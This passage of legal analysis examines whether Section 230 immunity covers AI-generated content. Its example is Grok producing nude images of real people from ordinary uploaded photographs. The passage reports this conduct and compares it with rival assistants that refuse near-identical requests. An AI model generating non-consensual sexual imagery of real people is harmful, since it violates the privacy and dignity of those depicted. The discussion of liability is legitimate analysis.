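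Grok's images are different because the company's own model produced them. The statute does not protect a company from liability for content that it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing. In a 2008 case about the housing website Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that a service loses immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

If a user uploads an ordinary photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version, the user provides only a lawful photograph and an instruction. The model adds the naked body, which is the part that makes the picture unlawful. On that reasoning, the company is at least a joint creator and should not have immunity.

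A company could reply that its assistant, like photo-editing software, is a neutral tool that carries out the user's instructions. Courts have sometimes protected services that gave all users the same general tools. The comparison is weak when the model generates the naked body, but stronger when it makes only a minor edit, such as cropping or brightening a picture that the user had already made sexual.

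The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 protects companies from liability for material their AI systems generate. At a 2023 hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that such material might not qualify, but remarks at a hearing are not binding. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also argued that it does not cover generative AI.

X would probably keep its immunity from most private lawsuits over a deepfake that a user made with another tool and posted on X. Its claim to immunity is much weaker when Grok makes the image and posts it in a reply.

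If a company lost immunity, the depicted person would still have to show that it broke a particular legal duty, for example by selling a defectively designed product or invading her privacy. The company's safeguards would then matter in an American court too, since a jury could compare what Grok did with the refusals of rival assistants given nearly the same requests.
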